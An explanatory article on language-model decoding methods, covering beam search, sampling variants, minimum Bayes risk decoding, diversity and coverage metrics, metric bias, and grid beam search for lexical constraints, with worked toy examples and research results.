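# Decoding methods for constrained and diverse text generation, and what they show about a language model's own abilities

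## How a language model's probabilities become text

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a passage. A separate procedure, the decoding method, picks the pieces. The simplest decoding methods take the most likely piece or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Others force chosen words into the output, hold it to a format such as valid JSON (a common notation for structured data), pick the best of many drafts, make several outputs differ, or add text found by a search. None of these methods changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, but they can change the output a great deal, which makes it harder to tell from the output what the model itself can do.

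The pieces are tokens, mostly fragments of words, and the vocabulary holds roughly 10,000 to 100,000 of them, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains. From the text so far the network computes one number z per token, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Every token therefore gets some probability, however silly it would be as a continuation. One token is an end marker, and the output stops when the decoding method picks it. The probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is the product of the steps:

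p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

where the last factor belongs to the end marker. Training fits these numbers to a large body of text, so a high probability means, in Aboulalaâ's phrase, "typical, not correct".

### Picking the tokens

A toy model whose tokens are whole words might continue the text "The" with "dog" (40% probability), "man" (35%), "frisbee" (15%), "boy" (8%) or "soup" (2%). After "The man", it gives "throws" 90%. After "The dog", it spreads the probability over several verbs, and the most likely, "catches", gets 35%.

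Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Here it produces "The dog catches", with probability 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14. It misses the more probable "The man throws", at 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315, because "man" is only the second most probable word after "The".

At each step, beam search extends several unfinished outputs with every possible token, then keeps the k most probable results. With k = 2, it keeps both "dog" and "man" and finds the better path. Greedy decoding is the case k = 1. Beams of three to five typically beat greedy decoding but are slower, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), and output quality falls beyond a certain width.

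Ancestral sampling draws each token at random with the probability the model gives it, so "The man throws" comes up in 31.5% of runs. It also opens with "soup" in 2% of runs. If every step of a 50-token output carries a 2% chance of a silly token, the output has a 64% chance of containing at least one. In practice, most sampling therefore reshapes the distribution before drawing from it. The table gives the toy model's first-step probabilities, in percent, under the usual rules.

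| Next word | Model | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 40 | 51 | 31 | 53 | 44 |
| man | 35 | 39 | 29 | 47 | 39 |
| frisbee | 15 | 7 | 19 | 0 | 17 |
| boy | 8 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| soup | 2 | 0.1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature divides every logit by a number t before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. At t = 1 the distribution is unchanged, and as t approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Above 1 the distribution flattens, so unlikely words such as "soup" become more probable.

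Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The number of tokens kept therefore varies with the context. At p = 0.85, nucleus sampling keeps three words after "The" but only "throws" after "The man". Top-k with k = 2 would keep one fewer word at the first step and one more at the second.

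No decoding rule is best for every task. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison on Llama 2 models in which no rule was clearly best for open-ended writing, while plain temperature sampling usually did better than the others on translation and code.

### Why the most probable output is often a bad one

Sampling at random would still have a purpose if computers could always find the single most probable output (the mode of the distribution), because that output can be a bad one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a neural model's most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences, and for 51.8% of the sentences it was the empty string. An exact search was possible because each added token can only lower an output's probability, so the search could abandon an unfinished translation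 as soon as it became less probable than the best complete one found so far.

The exact search produced much worse translations than the other two methods. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Greedy decoding scored 29.3, beam search with ten beams 30.3, and the exact search 2.1. Beam search did well because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences.

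Multiplying probabilities explains much of this. Suppose the end marker has probability 0.001 at the first step, and each of the 20 tokens in a good translation has probability 0.7. The good translation then has probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which is less than the empty string's 0.001. Sampling would return the empty string only about once in a thousand tries. Beam search with a beam of ten drops the empty string at the first step if ten ordinary openings score higher, and can't recover it later. The problem gets worse as the right answer gets longer, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable output was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

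They blamed a built-in bias in the model towards short outputs, and had some evidence for it. When they required translations to be at least a quarter of the source length, many of the best-scoring ones were not far above that minimum. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put more of the blame on the decoding rule. In their translation models, random samples reproduced the sentence lengths of human translations fairly well, while beam search outputs were too short. The models also spread probability over so many translations that, on text like the training data, the distinct ones among 1,000 samples together held on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of it, depending on the language pair. A single output with very little of the probability represents the rest poorly, so Eikema and Aziz proposed choosing the translation that agrees best with many samples instead (minimum Bayes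 risk decoding).

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfect model can have a terrible mode, or most probable output. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but a fraction ε of the training examples contains one of 10 fixed pieces of junk instead. Each good translation has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each piece of junk ε/10, so junk becomes the mode only when ε exceeds one third. If the task is instead to write a paper's abstract, with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good answers, the threshold drops to about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. One junk example in a trillion would then be far more than enough to make junk the mode, although someone reading samples from the model would almost never see it.

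A bad mode therefore doesn't prove that a model is bad, though Yoshida and colleagues note that it doesn't prove the model is good either. Their exact searches on LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters, fit this argument. The mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, and the other prompts were mostly factual questions with one short answer. The share fell to 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of the model trained further on full replies.

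In open-ended writing, the usual problem with searching for high-probability text is repetition. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 beams began repeating the name of a Mexican university. Each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable, so the search could not escape the loop. Pure sampling drifted into nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros", a larger example of the "soup" problem. Their remedy was to cut off the improbable tail of the distribution.

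### CommonGen and its two demands

Much of the research on getting required words into a text uses the task from *CommonGen* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). A model is given three to five common nouns and verbs, in no particular order, and asked for a simple sentence that uses all of them and describes an everyday scene. Inflected forms count. For *dog, frisbee, catch, throw*, a good answer is "a man throws a frisbee and his dog catches it". The word sets come from captions of photographs and videos, so the words in each set plausibly belong together, but no pair of words in a test set occurs together in the training data.

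The sentence must use every given word and describe something plausible, and it can meet one requirement without the other. For example, "The dog catches a frisbee" is plausible but leaves out *throw*, while "The dog throws a frisbee and catches it" uses every word but describes something dogs don't do.

Coverage measures the first demand. It is the percentage of required words that appear in the output, after reducing words to their dictionary forms, averaged over all the word sets. "The dog catches a frisbee" scores 75% because it contains three of the four required words. With four words per set, average coverage can be 95% even though one sentence in five is missing a word.

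For the second demand, Lin and colleagues relied mainly on human judges and on SPICE, which scores how closely the objects and relations in a sentence match those in human-written sentences. They found that a system could meet one demand well and the other badly. ConstLeven, which had word constraints built in but no large-scale pretraining, reached 94.5% coverage, compared with 79.1% for GPT-2 after training on the task. But when judges ranked six systems for plausibility, they put ConstLeven first for only 3.2% of the word sets and GPT-2 first for 21.5%. Lin and colleagues describe the typical ConstLeven output as frequent patterns strung together into nonsense.

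T5-Large, the strongest system by SPICE, had 95.3% coverage, close to the human 99.3%. Its SPICE score was 28.9, while human answers compared with one another scored 52.4. Some of that gap may be unfair to the model, since a sensible scene scores badly if no human wrote a similar one. Still, the models of the time had clearly learned to use the words long before they could reliably compose the scene.

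Lin and colleagues also tested the same trained models with a decoding method designed to force the required words into the output. The results were mixed, although the researchers concluded that it hurt every model. T5-Large scored lower on every measure, and its coverage of the required words fell to 84.0%, which is strange given the method's purpose. GPT-2 scored lower on BLEU, but its SPICE score rose from 23.6 to 26.8.

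Newer models need little help with the first demand. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested 36 models of the Llama 3 and GPT-4o generation with greedy or near-deterministic decoding. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, had about 96% coverage with the ordinary instruction. When the prompt also asked for the words in a fixed order, its coverage rose to 98.9%, but only about three quarters of its sentences followed the order. Scoring has changed too. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a language model as judge. The judge is told to choose between a model's sentence and a human's by how natural and common the scene is, and to favour sentences that use every word. This is convenient, but it no longer scores the two demands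 separately.

### Measuring a set of outputs

Many decoding methods return several outputs for one prompt, and pairwise BLEU measures how much those outputs differ. Shen, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *Mixture Models for Diverse Machine Translation*, compute it over all pairs of outputs, using each output in turn as the reference for each of the others. Identical outputs score 100, and a lower score means more variety. A set of unrelated bad sentences also scores low, so pairwise BLEU needs a quality score beside it.

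Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in the outputs divided by the total number of such sequences. "A man throws a frisbee" and "a man throws a ball" contain eight two-word sequences between them, five of them different, so distinct-2 is 5/8. (The original definition, in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), divides by the number of words, which would give 5/10. Scores from different papers are not always comparable.)

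Both measures compare only wording, which is easy to vary without saying anything new. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) found that, on CommonGen, word-overlap measures gave high diversity scores even to sentences whose words had been randomly shuffled. In one example, such a measure rated four near-paraphrases about a couple walking a dog as more diverse than four sentences with different content. Measures that compare numerical representations of meaning ranked the two sets correctly.

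The oracle score is the quality of the best output in a set of k, by whatever measure the task uses. *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) describes it as an upper bound on what diversity can contribute to finding a good answer. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Jinnai, Honda and colleagues, 2024) uses it in the same way, to see whether variety brings any output closer to a particular right answer. Adding outputs to a set can never lower its oracle score, so scores are comparable only at equal k. Identifying the best output also requires the reference answer, which a user doesn't have.

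### The model, the decoding method and the system

The model is the weights and the distribution p(y | x) they define. The decoding method is the procedure that turns this distribution into text. The system is the model, the decoding method and anything else the method uses during generation. BLEU, coverage and the judges' rankings all score a system's output. Welleck and colleagues make the same distinction in their notation, with one symbol for the language model and another for the "generator" built on it.

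Stahlberg and Byrne's scores of 2.1 and 30.3 thus belong to two systems that share one model. A decoding method can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) warns that the mistakes of an approximate search can cover up large flaws in a translation model, and argues for evaluating the model and the search separately. In the example of the repeating university name, the decoding method made the model look worse, since the same weights produced far better text under nucleus sampling.

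Plain decoding means greedy decoding or ordinary sampling from the prompt alone. A decoding aid is anything added to that, such as a constraint, a guide, a selection rule or retrieved text, and it can account for most of a score. For example, ConstLeven adds word constraints to an earlier system, the Levenshtein Transformer. ConstLeven covered 94.5% of the required CommonGen words, while the earlier system covered 63.8% without the constraints. The difference of about 31 points shows the effect of the constraints, but is very little evidence of whether the underlying model has everyday knowledge, such as what dogs do with frisbees.

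## Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Greedy decoding and beam search look for an output with a high probability. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks for the output that agrees best with everything else the model might have produced. To measure agreement it uses a utility function u(h, y), a score for how good candidate h would be if y were the right output. In translation, the utility can be an ordinary quality metric such as BLEU, with y in the place of the human reference. A candidate's expected utility is its average score over all the model's possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities:

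U(h) = Σ_y p(y | x) × u(h, y)

MBR decoding returns the candidate with the highest U(h). The name comes from decision theory, where "risk" means expected loss, and loss is negative utility.

Suppose a model has only four possible outputs, A, B, C and D. B, C and D are paraphrases of one another, and A differs from them. The utility is 0.8 between any two different paraphrases and 0.1 between A and any paraphrase, in both directions. Every output has utility 1 with itself.

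| Output | Probability | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.37 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.26 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.642 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.24 × 1 + 0.46 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.638 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.63 |

A is the most probable output, but MBR decoding chooses B. The model puts 70% of its probability on the message that B, C and D share, but splits it between those three wordings, so each is less probable than A. The empty translations that exact search returns would score poorly under MBR, because they have almost no utility if any other translation is right.

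The result depends on the utility. If u is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others, then U(h) equals p(h | x), and the rule returns A. Searching for the most probable output is therefore a special case of MBR decoding, with a utility so strict that a paraphrase of the right answer scores no better than a wrong answer.

### Estimating the average from samples

A real model has far too many possible outputs to sum over. Goel and Byrne applied MBR decoding to speech recognition in 2000, and Kumar and Byrne brought it to statistical machine translation in 2002 and 2004. Both pairs worked with a short list of high-probability outputs, and most early neural systems used the results of a beam search in the same way. Such a list gives a biased estimate of the average because it leaves out the many less probable outputs that together hold most of the probability.

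Eikema and Aziz replaced the list with random samples. Their procedure draws N outputs by ancestral sampling, scores each one against all N, and returns the one with the highest average:

Û(h) = (1/N) × Σ_n u(h, y_n)

This estimate is right on average for any N, but it can be noisy. With five samples from the model in the table, the procedure returns A whenever A comes up three or more times, which happens in 16% of runs. With 100 samples, it almost never returns A. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that, under certain assumptions, the method approaches the best possible choice at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of samples used as references. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many samples.

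Comparing N samples with one another takes N² calls to the utility function. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, used up to 405 samples, or 164,025 calls per sentence. The samples serve as both candidates and stand-ins for the right answer, but the two sets can differ in size. Scoring 1,005 candidates against 100 samples takes 100,500 calls and gave better translations on all three of their language pairs. A fast metric can also discard most of the candidates before a slower one ranks the rest. The candidates may come from any method, including beam search, but the samples that stand in for the right answer should come from plain ancestral sampling, because Eikema and Aziz found that nucleus samples and beam outputs skewed the estimate.

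Translation quality rose steadily as the number of samples increased from 30 to 405, both on the metric used as the utility and on BLEU, which was not used as the utility. Eikema and Aziz found no loss of quality from added computation like the one that occurs with wide beams in beam search.

Earlier work used simple metrics, such as word overlap, for speed. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) instead used neural metrics, which are networks trained to predict human ratings of a translation. Word overlap contains almost no knowledge of translation, but a neural metric adds what it has learned about good and bad translations, and some of the gain may come from that knowledge.

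Training can also build the gains from MBR decoding into a model's weights, so that the extra computation is needed only during training. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) describes training a model on outputs that MBR decoding selected from its own samples. After this training, Llama 2 13B improved by 7.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of replies to instructions, with greedy decoding alone. Models trained this way generally did as well with greedy decoding as the original models did with MBR decoding.

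### Majority voting as MBR decoding

Language models often answer questions better if they write out their reasoning first. Self-consistency, a method from Wang and colleagues, draws many such solutions, ignores the reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie et al., 2023) showed that this is MBR decoding with a utility u that is 1 if two solutions end in exactly the same final answer and 0 otherwise.

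Suppose four of ten solutions end in 42, three end in 36, and the other three each end in a different number. A solution ending in 42 has an average utility of 0.4, and one ending in 36 has 0.3, so MBR decoding and the vote both choose 42. The most probable single solution might still end in 36 if there is one standard way to reach 36 and a hundred ways to reach 42. Beam search looks for that most probable text, while voting looks for the most probable answer by adding up the probability of all the solutions that reach it.

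The equivalence explains why Wang and colleagues found that voting worked better on random samples than on beam search outputs, and best with sampling close to the unmodified distribution. MBR theory would predict this because unmodified samples give an unbiased estimate of each answer's probability. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that pure ancestral sampling, which the original experiments left out, might do better still. They also treat some methods for combining several models as MBR decoding. For example, choosing the output most similar to the outputs of all the models is MBR decoding with a mixture of those models as the distribution.

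Exact match is a poor utility for longer answers. Two sampled essays are almost never identical, so each essay would match only itself and the vote would be a tie. Later extensions of self-consistency therefore give credit for partial overlap, which amounts to minimum Bayes risk decoding with a graded utility.

### Why varied samples help

Each sampled output gives its own estimate of how good a candidate is, and MBR decoding averages the estimates. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, analyse this with a decomposition from the theory of ensembles, which are groups of predictors whose outputs one averages. Let q be the score a human would give the candidate, u_j the utility measured against sample j, and ū the mean of the u_j. Then

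(q − ū)² = mean of (q − u_j)² − mean of (ū − u_j)²

and averaging over all candidates gives the full result. The first term on the right is the bias, which is how far the individual estimates are from the human score. The second is the diversity, which is how far they are from one another. Diversity has a minus sign, so for a given bias, more of it means a smaller error.

Suppose the human score is 0.7 and three samples give 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, for a mean of 0.6. The bias is 0.057, the diversity is 0.047, and the squared error is 0.01. If the three samples had been near-copies of the second one, each would have given 0.4. The bias would then be 0.09, the diversity zero, and the squared error 0.09. The varied samples do better mainly because some of their scores are too high and others too low, while the copies' scores are all too low by the same amount.

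More varied samples aren't always better, because bias and diversity share a component, and spreading the estimates out tends to raise both. If every estimate were correct, there would be no diversity and no need for it. Kamigaito and colleagues compared five sampling methods on six datasets for translation, summarisation and image captioning. Ancestral sampling had the highest bias on all but one dataset, but it sometimes beat the other methods because its samples were more diverse. Human scores for every comparison would have cost too much, so the experiments used automatic scores against human-written references. The results support the theory only as far as those scores track human judgement.

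The same paper offers an explanation for the diminishing returns from more samples. If the samples are independent given the right answer, an extra sample never reduces the total information about that answer, but it adds less and less. On the captioning dataset NoCaps, scores were 42.9, 45.3, 46.8, 47.8 and 48.6 with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 samples. On English–German translation, the score rose only from 85.7 with 4 samples to 85.9 with 64.

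Variety can also come from the metric. Kamigaito and colleagues trained eight copies of their metric from different random starting points and averaged the results. With 64 samples, this raised the captioning score from 48.6 to 49.0 and the translation score from 85.9 to 86.1, which are small gains for eight times as many comparisons.

### Changing what counts as agreement

Averaging can lead to a bad choice when the good answers are of different kinds. Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give the example of a support agent who must answer a complaint about a faulty router with either a list of steps or a draft email, but not both. Standard MBR decoding chose a reply that mixed them.

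For example, suppose 60% of the samples are emails and 40% are lists. Utility is 0.8 between two replies in the same format and 0.1 between an email and a list, but one rare mixed reply has utility 0.6 with everything. An email then scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. The mixed reply scores 0.60, so minimum Bayes risk decoding selects it, although hardly any of the samples look like it.

To measure how common this is, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 sets of replies that mixed different formats, emotions or purposes (such as asking and informing), some 350,000 replies in all. They checked how often MBR decoding chose the reply that it would have chosen among replies of the same kind alone. It did so in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore as the utility and 48.3% with BLEURT, two neural metrics of similarity. They then tried three remedies:

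- A cut-off replaces every utility below a threshold with a small constant or zero. With a threshold of 0.7, the email in the example would score 0.48 and the mixed reply nothing.
- Clustering sorts the samples into groups by kind and runs MBR decoding within the largest group.
- Structure embeddings multiply each utility by a measure of how alike the two replies are in kind, so there is no need for hard boundaries between groups.

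On the constructed sets, the cut-off helped least and the other two remedies helped a great deal. On real instructions the order was different. With a 13-billion-parameter model and 30 samples, the cut-off raised the share of replies that an automatic judge preferred to GPT-4o's from 76.3% to 90.0% on the first turn of MT-Bench. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the gain was 11 replies. On the second turn the cut-off slightly lowered the score, from 71.3% to 70.0%, and on the larger AlpacaEval none of the remedies changed the score by more than half a point. The explanation given by Eikema and colleagues suggests that gains should be larger on questions with more varied replies, but they found no clear trend when they checked. The problem seems real, but it is less certain that fixing it explains the gain on MT-Bench.

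Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, drop the requirement that the answer be one of the samples. They convert each sampled text into the kind of object the task requires, such as a set of names or a graph of facts, and calculate the object with the lowest expected error. If the objects are sets and the error is the number of items by which two sets differ, the best answer contains every item that appears in at least half the samples.

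For example, a model asked which oceans border the United States might give the three samples {Pacific, Atlantic, Indian}, {Pacific, Arctic} and {Atlantic, Arctic}. The Pacific, Atlantic and Arctic each appear in two samples and the Indian Ocean appears in one, so the calculated answer is {Pacific, Atlantic, Arctic}. This answer is correct, even though none of the samples matched it. The calculation also takes one pass through the N samples, whereas comparing every pair takes N² steps.

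The rule can also return the empty set, as it does for {Pacific}, {Atlantic} and {Indian}, because no ocean appears in a majority of the sets. Tomov and colleagues regard this as a useful way to abstain, though it might not be useful to a user who wanted at least one ocean.

With 20 samples from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, the calculated sets differed from the correct ones by 0.729 items on average, compared with 0.838 for the best choice among the samples and 0.927 for greedy decoding. The order was the same for the three other models. However, the method minimises this same error, and its gain was smaller on the F1 score, which balances missing items against wrong ones. It scored 0.576, only slightly above the 0.570 for the best choice among the samples. For questions with a single answer, the method reduces to a majority vote, and it did about as well as beam search. Summaries give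 better evidence of improvement. When Tomov and colleagues combined facts from several summaries and turned the result back into text, a separate measure of accuracy rose from 0.849 to 0.876. A calculated object can't always be turned back into text, so the method suits tasks where the user needs the object itself.

Another variant starts from the fact that many metrics give a different score when the candidate and the reference swap places. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, use both directions. They rescale the table of utilities so that its entries behave like probabilities, and split the score of a candidate h against a sampled reference r into four parts:

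score(h) = Σ_r √( P(r | h)^α × P(h)^β × P(h | r)^γ × P(r)^δ )

P(h | r) is the candidate h's share of all the utility measured against the reference r, and P(r | h) is the share with the roles reversed. P(h) and P(r) weight the candidate and the reference. Setting α and β to 0 and γ and δ to 1 gives the same ranking as standard MBR decoding.

Sakai and colleagues tried nine values for each exponent on 12 translation tests, with 256 samples per sentence. The best settings depended mostly on the metric and much less on the task. For example, a higher α lowered the results with BLEU but usually raised them with BERTScore. The practical gain from tuning is slight so far. The best weights for one year's English–German test raised the next year's score on chrF, which compares short runs of characters, from 50.05 to 50.18.

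Other extensions, such as diverse MBR and k-medoids MBR, return several outputs at once, chosen to be similar to the samples but different from one another.

### Back to speech recognition

MBR decoding originated in speech recognition but had fallen out of use there, and beam search is now the standard. In *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, Jinnai (2026) tested it again on modern systems, mainly versions of OpenAI's Whisper. Jinnai measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken, and used BLEU as the utility so that the error rate would remain a separate check.

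On clear recordings from the LibriSpeech dataset, the largest Whisper model had an error rate of about 3.6% with beam search at every width. MBR decoding reached 3.1% with four samples and 2.9% with 64. With background noise as loud as the speech, MBR decoding lowered the rate from 8.1% to 5.7%. The two non-Whisper models gained almost nothing. One matched its best beam search result at 4.2%, and the other improved from 3.5% to 3.4%. With four samples, both did worse than greedy decoding.

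MBR decoding did much worse than beam search on AMI-IHM, a dataset of meeting recordings, with an error rate of 56.8% against 38.0%. Jinnai traced the higher error rate to utterances of fewer than six words. Meetings contain many remarks like "yeah" and "hmm", and the BLEU score between "yeah" and "yes" is zero. When nearly every comparison gives zero, the average can't distinguish a good candidate from a bad one. A utility that counts matching letters might have done better on these remarks, but the paper doesn't test one on them.

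### The limit set by the samples

Standard MBR decoding can only return one of its candidates. An output with a probability of 0.001 has about a 6% chance of appearing among 64 samples. Even if it appears, MBR decoding probably won't select it unless other samples resemble it.

The oracle score separates errors caused by a bad pool from errors caused by a bad choice within it. On 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, the error rate was 4.2% with greedy decoding and 3.3% with MBR decoding. Choosing the best of the 64 samples for each recording would have lowered it to 1.3%. So about 2 of MBR decoding's 3.3 percentage points came from the choice of sample, and no rule that picks from this pool could have removed the other 1.3. On the Japanese dataset ReazonSpeech, the character error rate was 29.1% with MBR decoding and would have been 14.9% with the best samples.

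Agreement also doesn't protect against a mistake that the model makes often. Jinnai notes that if a model's outputs tend to be too short, the output in the middle of them will be too short as well. If 40% of a model's solutions end in one wrong answer and 30% in the right one, drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The method of Tomov and colleagues can assemble a new answer, but it can't add an item, such as an ocean, that no sample mentions. Power sampling changes the pool of samples by drawing from a sharpened version of the model's distribution over whole outputs.

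### Higher scores without better text

MBR decoding picks the candidate that a metric rates highest, so a better score on that metric is weak evidence of better text. A common precaution is to evaluate with a different metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this precaution in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They used Gemini 1.0 Pro to sample 128 translations of each sentence across 14 language pairs, then ran MBR decoding with each of several metrics. The table shows some of the average scores. MetricX and the two COMET metrics are neural, while chrF is not.

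| Decoding | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.656 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| MBR with COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| MBR with chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

On each metric, the best-scoring system is the one that used that metric as its utility. This bias also extends to related metrics. MBR decoding with MetricX scores higher than greedy decoding on XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, but far lower on chrF. Without human judges, it would be hard to tell which of these two results is right.

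Kovacs and colleagues therefore collected professional-style error ratings for 400 passages in each of six language pairs, with the same rater marking every version of a passage. MBR decoding with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. In some cases, such as Chinese–English with MetricX as the utility, it was significantly worse, even though it had scored significantly better on other neural metrics.

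In one Chinese sentence, a seller who is asked whether an item has shipped says that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL chose a fluent English translation that wrongly says the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that metrics like MetricX can miss such errors because they compare a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source sentence, so an error that many samples share can look like a consensus. Bertsch and colleagues cite a similar earlier finding that MBR decoding with COMET produced more mistakes in names and numbers because the metric was not sensitive to them.

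Several earlier studies, including the one by Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, had found that human raters preferred MBR decoding with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues think the models may explain the difference. Older translation models often produced awkward sentences, so choosing translations with a metric that gives fluent ones higher scores could improve the output a lot. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and the raters scored them above the human reference translations. This left less room for improvement, so the harm from errors the metric misses could outweigh the gain.

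Combining metrics was the most effective remedy. In the simplest form, each metric ranks all 128 samples, and the system returns the one with the best average rank. In the sentence about the seller, two other metrics gave the false version a low score, which kept it from being selected. One such combination made significantly fewer errors than greedy decoding in the human evaluation and came first in five of the six language pairs. This result fits the analysis by Kamigaito and colleagues, since metrics with different faults give more diverse estimates. A version that needs less computation first uses metrics that need no reference to discard most of the samples, then compares only the remaining ones with each other.

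The human evaluation used one rater per passage and covered one translation model, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other models. Combining metrics also doesn't solve the problem of evaluation, because the combined systems still scored highest on the metrics in the combination. Kovacs and colleagues recommend human ratings wherever they are affordable.

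## Lexical constraints and the search for text that contains given words

A lexical constraint requires given words or phrases to appear in the output, or to be left out of it. For example, a translator may have to use a client's own term for a product, and a recipe should mention every ingredient. Minimum Bayes risk decoding can't supply a required word that none of the samples contain.

Banning a word is easier than requiring one, because the decoder can apply a ban at each step without knowing how the sentence will continue. It sets the word's probability to zero and rescales the rest, which is called masking. If the toy model from the first section may not use "soup", the probability of "dog" after "The" rises from 40% to 40.8%.

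Requiring a word is harder because the decoder must also choose where to put it. Suppose the output must contain "frisbee". The word fits well after "The man throws a" but badly after "The man", and if the decoder waits too long, the sentence ends without it. Ordinary beam search makes this worse. A candidate that has just added an improbable required word has a lower probability than other candidates, so the search tends to drop the candidates that are making progress toward meeting the constraint.

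### Grid beam search

Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, solved this problem by letting each partial text compete only with others that contain the same number of required tokens. They arrange the partial texts in a grid. The column is the number of tokens written so far, and the row is the number of required tokens among them. Each cell has its own beam, which holds the k most probable texts of that kind. A text can enter a cell by one of three moves:

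- Generate: take a text from the cell to the left and add a token that the model considers likely. The text stays in the same row.
- Start: take a text from the cell to the left and one row down, and add the first token of a required word or phrase that it doesn't yet contain.
- Continue: take a text that is partway through a required phrase and add the phrase's next token. Such a text has no other move until the phrase is complete.

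The search scores each text with the model's own probabilities, whichever move produced it. The output is the highest-scoring finished text in the top row, which holds the texts that contain every required token.

For the CommonGen words *dog, catch, frisbee*, the user supplies "catches" instead of "catch" because grid beam search needs exact word forms. The table shows a grid with one text per cell.

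| Required words included | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens | 5 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | – | – | dog catches frisbee | the dog catches frisbee | the dog catches a frisbee |
| 2 | – | dog catches | the dog catches | the dog catches a | the dog catches a ball |
| 1 | dog | the dog | the dog runs | the dog runs away | the man throws a frisbee |
| 0 | the | the man | the man throws | the man throws a | the man throws a ball |

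"The dog catches" can reach the top row by adding "frisbee" either immediately or after "a". Suppose the next word is "a" with probability 50% and "frisbee" with probability 1%. Adding "frisbee" immediately gives "the dog catches frisbee", with probability 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.01 = 0.0014, counting from "the". If "frisbee" has a probability of 30% after "the dog catches a", adding "a" first gives "the dog catches a frisbee", with probability 0.40 × 0.35 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.021. In the last column, this sentence therefore ranks above any extension of "the dog catches frisbee". If "ball" has a probability of 40% after "the dog catches a", then "the dog catches a ball" is more probable still, at 0.028, but it doesn't displace the "frisbee" sentence because it is in a different row.

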